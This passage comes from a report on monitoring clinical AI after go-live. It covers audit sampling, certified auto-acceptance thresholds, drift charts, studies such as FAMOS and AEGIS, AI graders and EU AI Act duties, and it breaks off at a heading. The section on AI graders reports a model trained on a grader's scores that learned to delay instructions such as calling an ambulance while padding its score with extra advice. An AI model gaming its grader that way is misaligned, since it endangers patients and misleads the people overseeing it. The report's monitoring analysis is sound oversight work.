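Rerunning the software on the same case can also help find doubtful cases, but only when the errors vary between runs. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* describes a patient with an inflamed gallbladder. A language-model agent wrongly diagnosed biliary colic, a milder condition, with a reliability score of 0.853 out of 1, high enough for automatic acceptance. The agent's other four runs gave the correct diagnosis, so rerunning it would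 have exposed the mistake. For some liver cancers in the same study, all five runs were wrong.

A sensible compromise is to review every low-confidence case and a random sample of the others. Suppose 1,000 low-confidence cases contain 30 errors, and a sample of 450 from the remaining 9,000 cases contains one error. That one error represents an estimated 20 among the 9,000, which brings the estimated total to 50. Clinicians would have missed those 20 if they had reviewed only the low-confidence cases.

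### Tests that need fewer expert answers

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose saving reviewers' time by running statistical tests in sequence, starting with those that need no expert answers. They cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. Their position paper includes no experiments and does not cover language models.

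Each test compares data from before go-live with data from after it. The sequence runs as follows:

1. Compare the inputs, such as patients' ages, laboratory values or image features. Nobody needs to know the right diagnoses for this.
2. Compare how common the disease is. This takes a modest number of labels, meaning right answers supplied by a clinician or another reference standard.
3. Test whether the relation between inputs and disease has changed, which takes more labels.
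4. If any of these comparisons shows a significant change, test whether the software's performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. The hospital can also test performance against a fixed minimum.
5. If performance has fallen, find the patient groups with the largest decline, collect more labels for them and recalibrate the model.

Many of the comparisons can use a permutation test, which does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. The analyst measures the difference between the two periods, then shuffles the "before" and "after" labels at random across all the cases and measures the difference again. The analyst repeats the shuffle 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one.

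The weakness is that the hospital tests performance only if the earlier tests detect a change. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that these earlier tests lose power when the data have many dimensions, as images do. If they miss a harmful change, the hospital never runs the performance test. Detecting a harmless change is less dangerous. A new scanner may change the inputs significantly without affecting accuracy, and the hospital then wastes some labels finding that out. A small random audit that continues whatever the early tests find would guard against missing a harmful change.

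Accuracy can also decline in one group of patients while overall accuracy stays stable. The proposal includes a test that can detect this by marking each prediction as right or wrong and checking whether the errors have moved to different kinds of patients, but this test needs labels too.

The paper suggests several ways to work with limited labels. A hospital might use readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for readmission within 90, although such stand-ins can become less reliable over time. It might label the cases in which the model is least certain, but this can miss errors the model makes with confidence. Or it might use an existing method that chooses which cases to label without raising the rate of false alarms.

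Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *A label-efficient two-sample test* for studies in which measurements are cheap but finding out which group a person belongs to is expensive. In their Alzheimer's disease example, researchers want to know whether smartphone recordings of gait, speech and typing differ between people with and without a build-up of the protein amyloid. Phones can record thousands of people, but only an expensive brain scan shows who has the build-up.

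They first scan a small random sample and train a classifier to estimate each person's probability of having amyloid from the phone data. They then scan the people with the highest and lowest probabilities, in equal numbers, until the budget runs out. Finally, they apply the Friedman-Rafsky test to everyone they have scanned. The test joins all the data points into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links between people from different groups. If the groups differ, people's data points are mostly close to those of others in their own group, so few links cross between groups.

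Picking the most extreme people does not create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of all people have amyloid and the phone data contain no information about it. Two neighbours then belong to different groups with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, whoever the researchers choose. If the data are informative, some people have a 90% probability of amyloid, and two such neighbours differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Choosing these people makes a real difference easier to see. *Advanced Tutorial* (2025) restates the result that a permutation test controls the false-alarm rate regardless of how the measurements guided the selection. On simulated data, handwritten digits and Alzheimer's data, Li and colleagues found real differences more often this way than with random selection under the same budget.

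A hospital checking its software can't use the method directly. It already knows which films came before go-live and which came after, but it lacks the correct diagnoses. Someone has to adapt the test before it can detect falling accuracy, and Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as an open problem. The test also gives only a yes or no. Extreme cases are a poor guide to the overall miss rate, so a hospital that wanted the rate would have to rely on the initial small random sample.

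### Thresholds certified by a lower confidence bound

Two methods from 2026 use a sample to decide in advance which outputs can take effect without review. Both set a threshold on a reliability score and allow outputs to be accepted automatically only if a lower confidence bound on accuracy reaches a target. This is the same logic as the rule of three, applied to accuracy.

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* obtains its score by hiding the agent's diagnosis and reasoning and having the same language model rate whether the collected evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. In the main tests, the researchers took 300 cases with known answers and set the threshold so that the top-scoring half, 150 cases, would go through. They then calculated the Wilson lower bound on accuracy in that half,

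(p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the share of right answers, n is 150 and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. The target is 95%. With three errors in 150 cases the bound is 95.1%, which passes, and with four it is 94.2%, which fails. If a single run of the agent fails, the researchers try a consensus of five runs. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician.

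They fixed the share at half before looking at the answers. Searching the 300 cases for the threshold that accepts the most would have favoured one that happened to do well on those cases, and thresholds chosen this way often failed on new cases.

The procedure was repeated on 200 random splits of each dataset to see how often it gives the right verdict. Each split was certified on one part and checked on the other, and it counted as falsely certified if it passed on the first but fell below the target on the second.

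| Dataset | Cases | Accuracy in accepted half, single run | Certified and met target | Falsely certified | All sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions | 551 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Mixed specialties (target 90%) | 274 | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer | 181 | 98.9% | 28.0% | 0% | 72.0% |

For abdominal pain, a single run usually failed, but the five-run consensus passed. For the mixed specialties, replacing the small model with larger ones raised accuracy in the accepted half to 81% and 86%, which was still not enough.

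The liver result shows how much sample size matters. Accuracy in the accepted half was as high as for the acute conditions, but only 120 cases were available for certification, so the accepted half contained 60. With 60 cases, a single error lowers the bound to 92.9%. Sample size was also the obstacle when the researchers raised the target to 98% for the two larger datasets. A sample of 150 can then pass only with no errors, and more than 85% of splits ended with every case going to a clinician.

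A low rate of false certification can also be misleading. When the researchers removed radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, only 3 of 200 splits (1.5%) passed, and all three passes were false. The bound usually stopped an unsuitable system, but a hospital that got a pass on those records would have been wrong to trust it. The splits also reuse the same cases, so they are not 200 independent trials. For the acute conditions, the same small language model was the main judge of whether a diagnosis was right, although a larger model agreed with it in 99.5% of cases.

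Chatrath and colleagues, who work at the company Scale AI, certify the combined accuracy of AI and human reviewers instead. If a share c of cases goes through automatically with accuracy a, and reviewers are right in a share h of the others, overall accuracy is

c × a + (1 − c) × h.

One study chose a confidence threshold for each system on 375 cases, froze it, and used another 375 to calculate a lower bound on accuracy with human review. To qualify, a system's lower bound had to reach 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 qualified with 29.6% of its cases sent to human review and GPT-5.4 with 39.2%. The two were almost equally accurate on their own (72.5% and 72.8%), but Sonnet's stated confidence was better at identifying its errors. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases reviewed, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

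Choosing a threshold that only just met the target on the first half of the data worked poorly. Across all the targets tested, 46% of policies chosen this way qualified on the second half, compared with 95% when they had to beat the target by at least five percentage points on the first half.

These figures assume that human reviewers are right 90% of the time, which nobody tested. GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if they are right at least 89% of the time. The cases that reach reviewers are likely to be harder than average. Reviewers who can see the AI's answer may also follow it when it is wrong, so the evidence-sufficiency researchers recommend hiding the proposed diagnosis from them by default.

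Combining the two accuracies also obscures how often the answers are right for patients whose cases nobody reviews. By the formula, GPT-5.4's accepted answers were right only about 78% of the time, and the assumed 90% for reviewed cases raised the total to 82.8%. For unreviewed cases, accuracy among the accepted answers is the more relevant measure. A 76% target is also barely above the 75.7% that the best systems achieved alone.

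Both targets fall far short of what a hospital would want for X-rays that nobody will read again. By the rule of three, about 60 cases without an error support a claim of 95% accuracy, but a claim of 99.8% requires 1,500. Either claim holds only for patients like those in the sample. In the liver study, accuracy in the accepted half approached or fell below 95% when bile duct cancers, which the agent often mistook for the more common type, made up at least a fifth of the cases. A hospital would notice such a change only if it kept reviewing some of the cases that passed its certified threshold.

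## Automated drift monitoring and when it calls for human review

Automated monitoring software tracks a live system's inputs and outputs and alerts staff when either departs from an earlier pattern. It can cover every case, unlike a sampled audit, but most of what it measures is only indirectly linked to accuracy, so people still have to find out whether an alarm means patients are at risk.

### One monitoring cycle

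Suppose a hospital uses software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. For each film, the monitoring system records the input, the output and the circumstances. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for prostate biopsies, recommends logging the software version, the scanner and staining conditions, the quality-control result, the AI's output and the pathologist's final diagnosis. The log should also record whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion, and why.

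The monitoring system compares the software's results from recent weeks with those from a reference period in which somebody had checked its accuracy. For example, the software might have classified 10% of films as abnormal then and 14% now. If the difference exceeds a limit the hospital set in advance, the system raises an alarm.

Staff start with the causes that are easiest to check. They compare the start of the rise with the dates of any changes, such as a new X-ray machine, a different routing rule or a software update. If nothing fits, pneumonia may have become more common, and the software may be working correctly. To find out, clinicians read a sample of recent films without seeing the software's results.

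The hospital's next step depends on what the reviewers find. If the false alarms come from one machine, the hospital can restrict the software to films from the others. If a risk score still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high, the vendor can recalibrate them to match recent outcomes. If the software is missing disease on every machine, the hospital should withdraw it and go back to having radiologists read the films, which is possible only if it still has enough radiologists. The hospital usually can't repair the model itself. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden explains in an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are locked after approval and need retraining and validation for any improvement.

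### Signals with and without right answers

| What the hospital watches | Needs right answers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages or pixel values | No | Many changes are harmless |
| Share of cases flagged | No | More disease and more false alarms both raise it |
| Disagreement among models | Only to train the models | Models can share a mistake |
| Clinicians' agreement with the AI | No | Depends on trust as well as accuracy |
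| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes | Missed disease is rare and may stay unknown |
| Calibration | Yes, from later outcomes | Treatment can change the outcome |

Accuracy can fall while everything in the first two rows stays the same. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 films show disease, and the software flags 80 of those and 20 healthy ones. Later it flags 60 diseased films and 40 healthy ones. It still flags 10% of films, but its sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 60%. If this happened because disease now looks different on the film, while the mix of people who come for X-rays hasn't changed, the usual summaries of the inputs may not move either.

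### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from the expected value, so that a modest but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. The rule is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, k is an allowance that the hospital subtracts each time, and h is the alarm limit. A common choice for k is halfway between the normal value and the value the hospital wants to detect. If the software normally flags 10 films in 100 and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 14, k is 12. Suppose the hospital checks 100 films a week and the true rate rises in week 5:

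| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films flagged, x | 11 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| x − 12 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

With h at 8, the alarm comes in week 9. No single week stands out, since even at the old rate about one week in 25 would have 16 or more flagged films. Because S never drops below zero, earlier good weeks can't mask a later decline, as they can when a hospital pools a year of audits. To detect a fall in the rate, the hospital needs a second chart that adds up departures in the other direction.

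Lowering h to 5 would bring the alarm forward to week 7 but cause more false alarms. If the rate never changed, a chart would raise a false alarm about every 45 weeks on average with h at 5, compared with about every three years at 8. The average delay in detecting a rise to 14 would be about three and a half weeks at 5 and five weeks at 8. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and a hospital running 20 such charts with h at 5 would get a false one about every two weeks.

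### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tests a service that monitors inputs, outputs and clinicians' behaviour without correct answers to compare against. The service runs on a platform made by the London company Newton's Tree, which employs some of the researchers. It is federated, meaning each hospital processes its own films and shares only summary results. In a simulation, the researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 past films at one NHS trust and 564 at another.

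To monitor inputs, the researchers used an image model to turn each film into a list of numbers and measured how far each film lay from the average. This flagged 78 of the 898 films at the first trust as outliers. The researchers say 90% of the outliers had real quality issues, most often poor positioning, although their breakdown covers only 66 films. The number of outliers is weak evidence about drift because the cut-off was set slightly above the 90th percentile of the same films' distances, so nearly a tenth of the films would have exceeded it whatever they looked like. The method seems more useful for finding poor images than for detecting change.

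They monitored outputs with a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart. For each finding, they estimated the probability p that the software would report it in a patient of a given age and sex. To test whether the odds of a positive output have doubled, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) for each positive and subtracts ln(1 + p) for each negative. A positive adds 0.60 when p is 10% and 0.29 when p is 50%, so an influx of older patients, who are expected to have more findings, is less likely to trigger an alarm.

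Four charts signalled a change, including one that tracked increases in reports of mediastinal masses (masses in the middle of the chest). Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. They tracked 40 findings, each with one chart for increases and one for decreases, so chance alone would produce about four signals. They did not compare the outputs with a reference standard, so they could not tell whether any of the four signals reflected a real problem.

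The researchers also asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's output on 180 films, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, by the researchers' model, although no reader's chart crossed its limits. The researchers suggest in the abstract that automation bias was growing, but acknowledge in the results that the readers may have been learning when to trust the software. Blinded readings of some of the same films would help distinguish these explanations.

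The input and output results cover only the first trust because the platform kept raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data after that. At a hospital with the same setting, a slow decline could trigger an alarm only after the platform had deleted the data from the early films.

### Stanford's ensemble monitor

The Stanford monitor for brain-bleed detection uses disagreement among models. In Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, five submodels with different designs read each CT scan independently, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial product. It needs no access to the product's inner workings. The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans:

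| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was right on 91% of the scans where all five agreed with it and on 65% of the others, so disagreement is a useful warning. But all five agreed with 138 of its 592 wrong outputs, or 23%. Stanford reports these 138 errors as 4% of all scans, which makes the monitor look much better at catching errors than it is. The product had missed a bleed in 117 of the 138. Most of the 138 errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble a bleed.

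The monitor flags a positive output as doubtful when no more than two submodels agree with it, and a negative output only when none do. The researchers compared the relative gain in accuracy, if radiologists corrected the flagged errors, with the rate of false alarms:

| Share of patients with a bleed | Positive outputs: gain | Positive outputs: false alarms | Negative outputs: gain | Negative outputs: false alarms |
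|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For negative outputs, the benefit shrinks as bleeds become rarer, and at 5% prevalence the false alarms outweigh it. This is a serious limitation for autonomous use, where a hospital would want a monitor to catch missed disease among the many patients the software clears.

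The submodels need labelled scans for training, up to 18,370 in this study, and a monitor for another disease would need its own set. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that performance differed by gender, age and race. They propose tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but they tested only case-by-case warnings.

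### AEGIS and its decision rules

AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institutet, turns measurements into decisions. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, published in npj Digital Medicine in October, designed it for products that developers periodically retrain. After each retraining, AEGIS issues one of four decisions about the new version. It can also raise an ALARM about the version already in use. An earlier preprint by Afdideh and colleagues sets out example rules:

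| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| REJECT | The new version falls below a minimum for performance or safety |
| CLINICAL REVIEW | It is only just above the minimum, or worse than a fixed reference by more than a set tolerance |
| CONDITIONAL APPROVAL | Inputs have shifted slightly, or there is a concern such as unfairness between patient groups |
| APPROVE | It passes every check |
| ALARM | On new data, the version in use falls below its own minimum or its earlier performance, or inputs have shifted greatly |

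The researchers tried the framework on a sepsis model built from historical intensive care records. They used ordinary data up to round 5 and introduced problems after that. The sensitivity figures come from a fixed set of 4,067 patients.

| Round | New data or problem | Drift score | Sensitivity of new version | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ordinary data | 0.000 | 0.753 | APPROVE |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.412 | 0.809 | CONDITIONAL APPROVAL |
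| 7 | Clean new data, contaminated training data | 0.000 | 0.702 | CLINICAL REVIEW |
| 8 | Extreme distortion of 100 patients' data | 1.000 | 0.697 | APPROVE + ALARM |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.029 | 0.824 | APPROVE |
| 10 | Corrupted data and labels for 25,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.428 | REJECT + ALARM |

In round 6 the inputs shifted, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.924 to 0.922. Sensitivity rose, while specificity fell from 0.929 to 0.881. In round 7 the inputs showed no shift, but sensitivity fell. Bad training data caused that drop, not a change in patients, but monitoring only the inputs would still have missed it.

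The result in round 8 is hard to defend, because AEGIS approved a version that was slightly less sensitive than the one it had just sent for clinical review. The researchers' comparison of rule sets shows that a simpler set would have sent this version to clinicians too.

Engineered problems can test whether the rules work as intended, but not whether the framework would detect ordinary drift, so the researchers also compared batches of patients from a second hospital with patients from the first. The drift score appears to be the share of 34 measurements whose distribution changed significantly (0.412 is 14 of 34). No batch of 100 patients from the second hospital reached the 0.30 threshold for minor drift, but 11% of batches of 200 and all batches of 500 did. Batches from the first hospital caused no false alarms at any size. A unit with 50 suitable patients a month would need about ten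 months to collect a batch of 500.

The score depends on the size of the batch as well as the size of the shift, because statistical tests detect smaller differences in larger samples. The same difference between hospitals scored 0.153 on average with 100 patients and 0.538 with 1,000. A fixed threshold therefore makes sense only for batches of a fixed size. No batch reached the ALARM threshold of 0.90, so the drift score would not have triggered an ALARM if the model had been moved to a different hospital.

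The researchers also tested AEGIS on software that outlines brain tumours, using scans taken before surgery and after treatment. They scored the overlap between the software's outline and the reference outline from 0 to 1. Between rounds 7 and 11, the average score fell from 0.742 to 0.707 on a fixed test set but rose from 0.892 to 0.931 on newly arriving scans. AEGIS rejected every new version from round 8 onwards. The new versions may have become worse at a kind of scan that still matters, or the fixed set may no longer have resembled the scans coming in. Someone who knows which patients the hospital now treats has to decide which explanation is right.

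Both tests used past data, and the thresholds were illustrative. The drift score measures changes in the inputs but not changes in how those inputs relate to disease, which the researchers leave for future work.

### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

As noted earlier, treatment prompted by a score can make the score's correct warnings count as false alarms, and the effect can be large. Suppose a sepsis score flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment, so its true PPV is 40%. Staff treat 70 of the flagged patients, mostly those who look ill, and treatment prevents half of the expected deteriorations.

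| Flagged patients | Look ill | Look well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Treated | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Treated and deteriorate anyway | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Not treated | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Not treated and deteriorate | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Only 24 patients deteriorate, so the PPV appears to have dropped to 24%. If the hospital recalibrated the score to match that rate, it would lower the predicted risk of patients like these. Fewer would cross the alert threshold, and some would miss the treatment that had been protecting such patients.

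Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because most of them looked well. Eight of the 30 (27%) deteriorated. Weighting can correct for this, as it does for an uneven audit sample. Staff left 10 of the 60 ill-looking patients untreated, so each represents six, and the 6 who deteriorated count as 36. Each untreated patient who looked well represents two, so the 2 who deteriorated count as 4. The total is 40 of 100, which gives the true PPV.

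The correction works only if the record contains whatever led staff to treat one patient and not another. A nurse's unrecorded worry would bias the result if it influenced treatment. The correction also fails if staff treat every patient who looks ill, because no untreated patients remain to represent that group. If staff leave very few patients of one kind untreated, each may represent dozens of others, which makes the estimate unstable.

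A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding a small random share of alerts and following those patients. This gives a clean comparison, but withholding alerts is hard to justify if they save lives. Withholding them may be more acceptable for patients just above the alert threshold, where the benefit is least certain.

Reviewers can also judge the warning by evidence unaffected by treatment, such as a blood culture taken before the first antibiotic in a sepsis case. A clinician could also read the record up to the alert, without seeing the score or what happened later, and decide whether the patient needed treatment. This review takes more work and measures a clinical opinion instead of an outcome, but it doesn't count a prevented death as a false alarm.

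### Language models as judges

Monitoring the quality of written outputs, such as visit notes, requires scoring them first. One vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues, so developers increasingly use AI graders, often called judges, for this. An AI grader can rate every note against a list of criteria, and a hospital can chart its scores like any other measurement, though the chart's reliability depends on how accurately the AI grades the notes.

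AI graders can miss the most serious errors. In the evaluation of advice on children's care, they agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. They also have trouble detecting omissions. Telling them to check that a note was complete did not help much, and checking each fact in the transcript against the note improved detection only partly. If a note-writing system began to leave out instructions to seek emergency care, its scores could stay level.

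The problem gets worse when developers use the scores to improve the system. If they try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score, they will favour prompts that produce errors the grader overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model trained on a grader's scores that learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI grader and by 13.1 according to a grader from a different model family. The same prompt cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

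A grader can also drift, for instance when its developer updates the underlying model. A fall in scores could then mean worse notes or a stricter grader. To tell these apart, a hospital can have the grader rescore a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already rated. If those scores change, the grader has changed. If they hold steady, the notes may have got worse, but the grader may also be misjudging notes about kinds of patients that the fixed set doesn't include. Clinicians therefore need to rate fresh notes as well, without seeing the grader's scores.

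Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the grader on audited cases. A chart reading past the threshold, a serious harm or the return of a known failure should prompt a review of the clinical system, the grader, its criteria and the mix of patients. Switching the grader off immediately may be wrong, because the grader may be blocking unsafe outputs or sending urgent cases to clinicians. The hospital needs a tested fallback for these tasks before the grader goes live.

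Human checks on AI graders are still limited. In one review cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used AI graders had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

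## What regulators and professional bodies require after go-live

Once a system is live, regulators can require the manufacturer to monitor its performance across all customers, the hospital to oversee the system it uses, and clinicians to review individual cases. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on the first two duties but does not require a clinician to review each case. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a consolidated text of the current wording, including the July 2026 changes.

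Under the Act, a provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. In clinical AI, the provider is usually the manufacturer and the deployer is usually the hospital. A hospital that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is both.

| Duty | Who has it | Article | Applies to medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
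| Monitoring the product | Manufacturer | 72 | August 2026 on paper, August 2028 in practice |
| Overseeing the system in use | Hospital | 26 | 2 August 2028 |
| Reviewing individual cases | Nobody, for medical AI | None | – |

### Monitoring by the manufacturer

Article 72 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a product's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so they cannot just wait for complaints. The data can come from hospitals or other sources, and must allow the manufacturer to judge whether the product still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. These could include the problem in Vaid's simulation, where models in use made one another less accurate.

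The Act does not mention blinded comparison, but its accuracy rules provide an argument for it. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and the manufacturer must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. A company that declares a sensitivity of 97% cannot check that figure in use unless it knows how many abnormal films its software has cleared, which approval rates and drift charts do not show.

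Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the product's nature and risks, and leaves the method to the manufacturer. It does not clearly rule out relying on drift charts and incident reports alone. The Act doesn't set a review rate either. Article 17 requires a manufacturer to write down which tests it will carry out before, during and after development, and how often, but sets no minimum frequency.

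The Commission was supposed to set a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let manufacturers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance could still recommend blinded audits.

Updates can bring new obligations. A change counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the product's intended purpose. Manufacturers can therefore describe changes such as scheduled retraining in advance, but must then list them in the instructions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on a similar process, in which it agrees to changes before the manufacturer makes them.

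### Oversight by the hospital

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital to follow the manufacturer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Van de Sande et al. propose similar conditions but also ask for time to assess outputs, which the Act does not mention. A hospital could argue that assigning a well-trained but rushed radiologist meets the requirement, though a regulator could reply that "support" includes time.

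The hospital must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the manufacturer. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and stop using it. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.

A hospital's monitoring duties therefore depend largely on the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions for a chest X-ray product require hospitals to re-read 500 randomly chosen cleared films a year without seeing the software's result, a hospital that skips the audit is breaking the rules. If they only require staff to watch for error messages, the hospital may have no duty to measure accuracy. The manufacturer has some reason to require little monitoring, because a demanding audit makes the product more expensive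 to use. But it also depends on hospitals for much of the data that Article 72 requires it to analyse.

Hospitals and manufacturers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is longer than the 30 days for which the FAMOS platform kept raw data, but it could still be too short for cancer screening, where a missed tumour may take a year or more to be discovered. The logs record events and need not include the images, so a hospital that plans to re-read old images has to keep those too.

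The Omnibus also allows hospitals to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias in a high-risk system, but it explicitly does not require them to look for such bias.

One duty, in force since February 2025, already requires hospitals and manufacturers to attend to their staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus weakened it to taking measures that support such knowledge, without requiring any particular level. The Pakistani trial suggests that training alone is unlikely to be enough.

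### Review of individual cases

Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly a rule about design. A manufacturer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, "in any particular situation"
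- stop it safely

The article requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require anyone to look at each output before it takes effect.

It is debatable whether software that clears X-rays without a radiologist meets the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement. On a strict reading, a person must be able to override any result, which is of little use if nobody looks at the X-ray. On a looser reading, it is enough that someone monitors the system as a whole and can switch it off. The looser reading fits the text better, because the Act defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy and says explicitly when people must check every case. Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it,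 but nothing similar applies to medical AI. The article does not require even this check to be blinded.

American regulation sets fixed review rates in some cases, such as the 10% rule for cervical smears and Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals.

### The dates for medical devices

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. The list includes the two medical device regulations. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, says the political agreement of 7 May 2026 settled a long-running question, and that AI-enabled devices must comply with both the Act and device law. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, had wanted the AI requirements applied through the device regulations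 alone. It pointed out that industrial AI, unlike medical devices, had won an exemption.

The EU AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under it, the rules that contain Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law, including medical devices. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

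The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, so manufacturers' monitoring duty formally began on 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes a medical device high-risk and the requirements manufacturers have to check their products against do not apply until August 2028. The duty will probably have little effect on devices before then.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the 2028 date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. ChestLink has had its CE mark since 2022, so it could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which would limit the exemption considerably if public hospitals count as public authorities.

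This exemption is poorly suited to drift because a system can perform worse while its design stays the same. The VA risk score lost a fifth of its PPV without any change to its weights. The exemption could also discourage manufacturers from making a major redesign to a model that is losing accuracy, because the new version would have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

The requirements could also become lighter before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can be excused from overlapping requirements. The European Parliament and Council limited these exemptions to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the human oversight rules in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26 or the monitoring duty in Article 72. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 may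 take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026).

### Device law

Until August 2028, manufacturers' obligations in the EU come mainly from the regulations on medical devices (2017/745) and in vitro diagnostics (2017/746). The AI Act builds on these. A manufacturer that already has a monitoring system and plan under device law can add the Act's requirements to them, provided the result gives equivalent protection.

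The Act also leaves most incident reporting for medical devices to device law. Its own reporting duty covers devices only when an incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. For other high-risk systems, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Under both the Act and device law, someone must first discover the harm, which may never happen if nobody re-reads the film.

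Britain has its own post-market surveillance rules for devices. The EU's AI Act covers deployers outside the EU only if the system's output is used in the EU, so it would not normally apply to an NHS hospital that uses AI on its own patients.

### The radiology societies' statement

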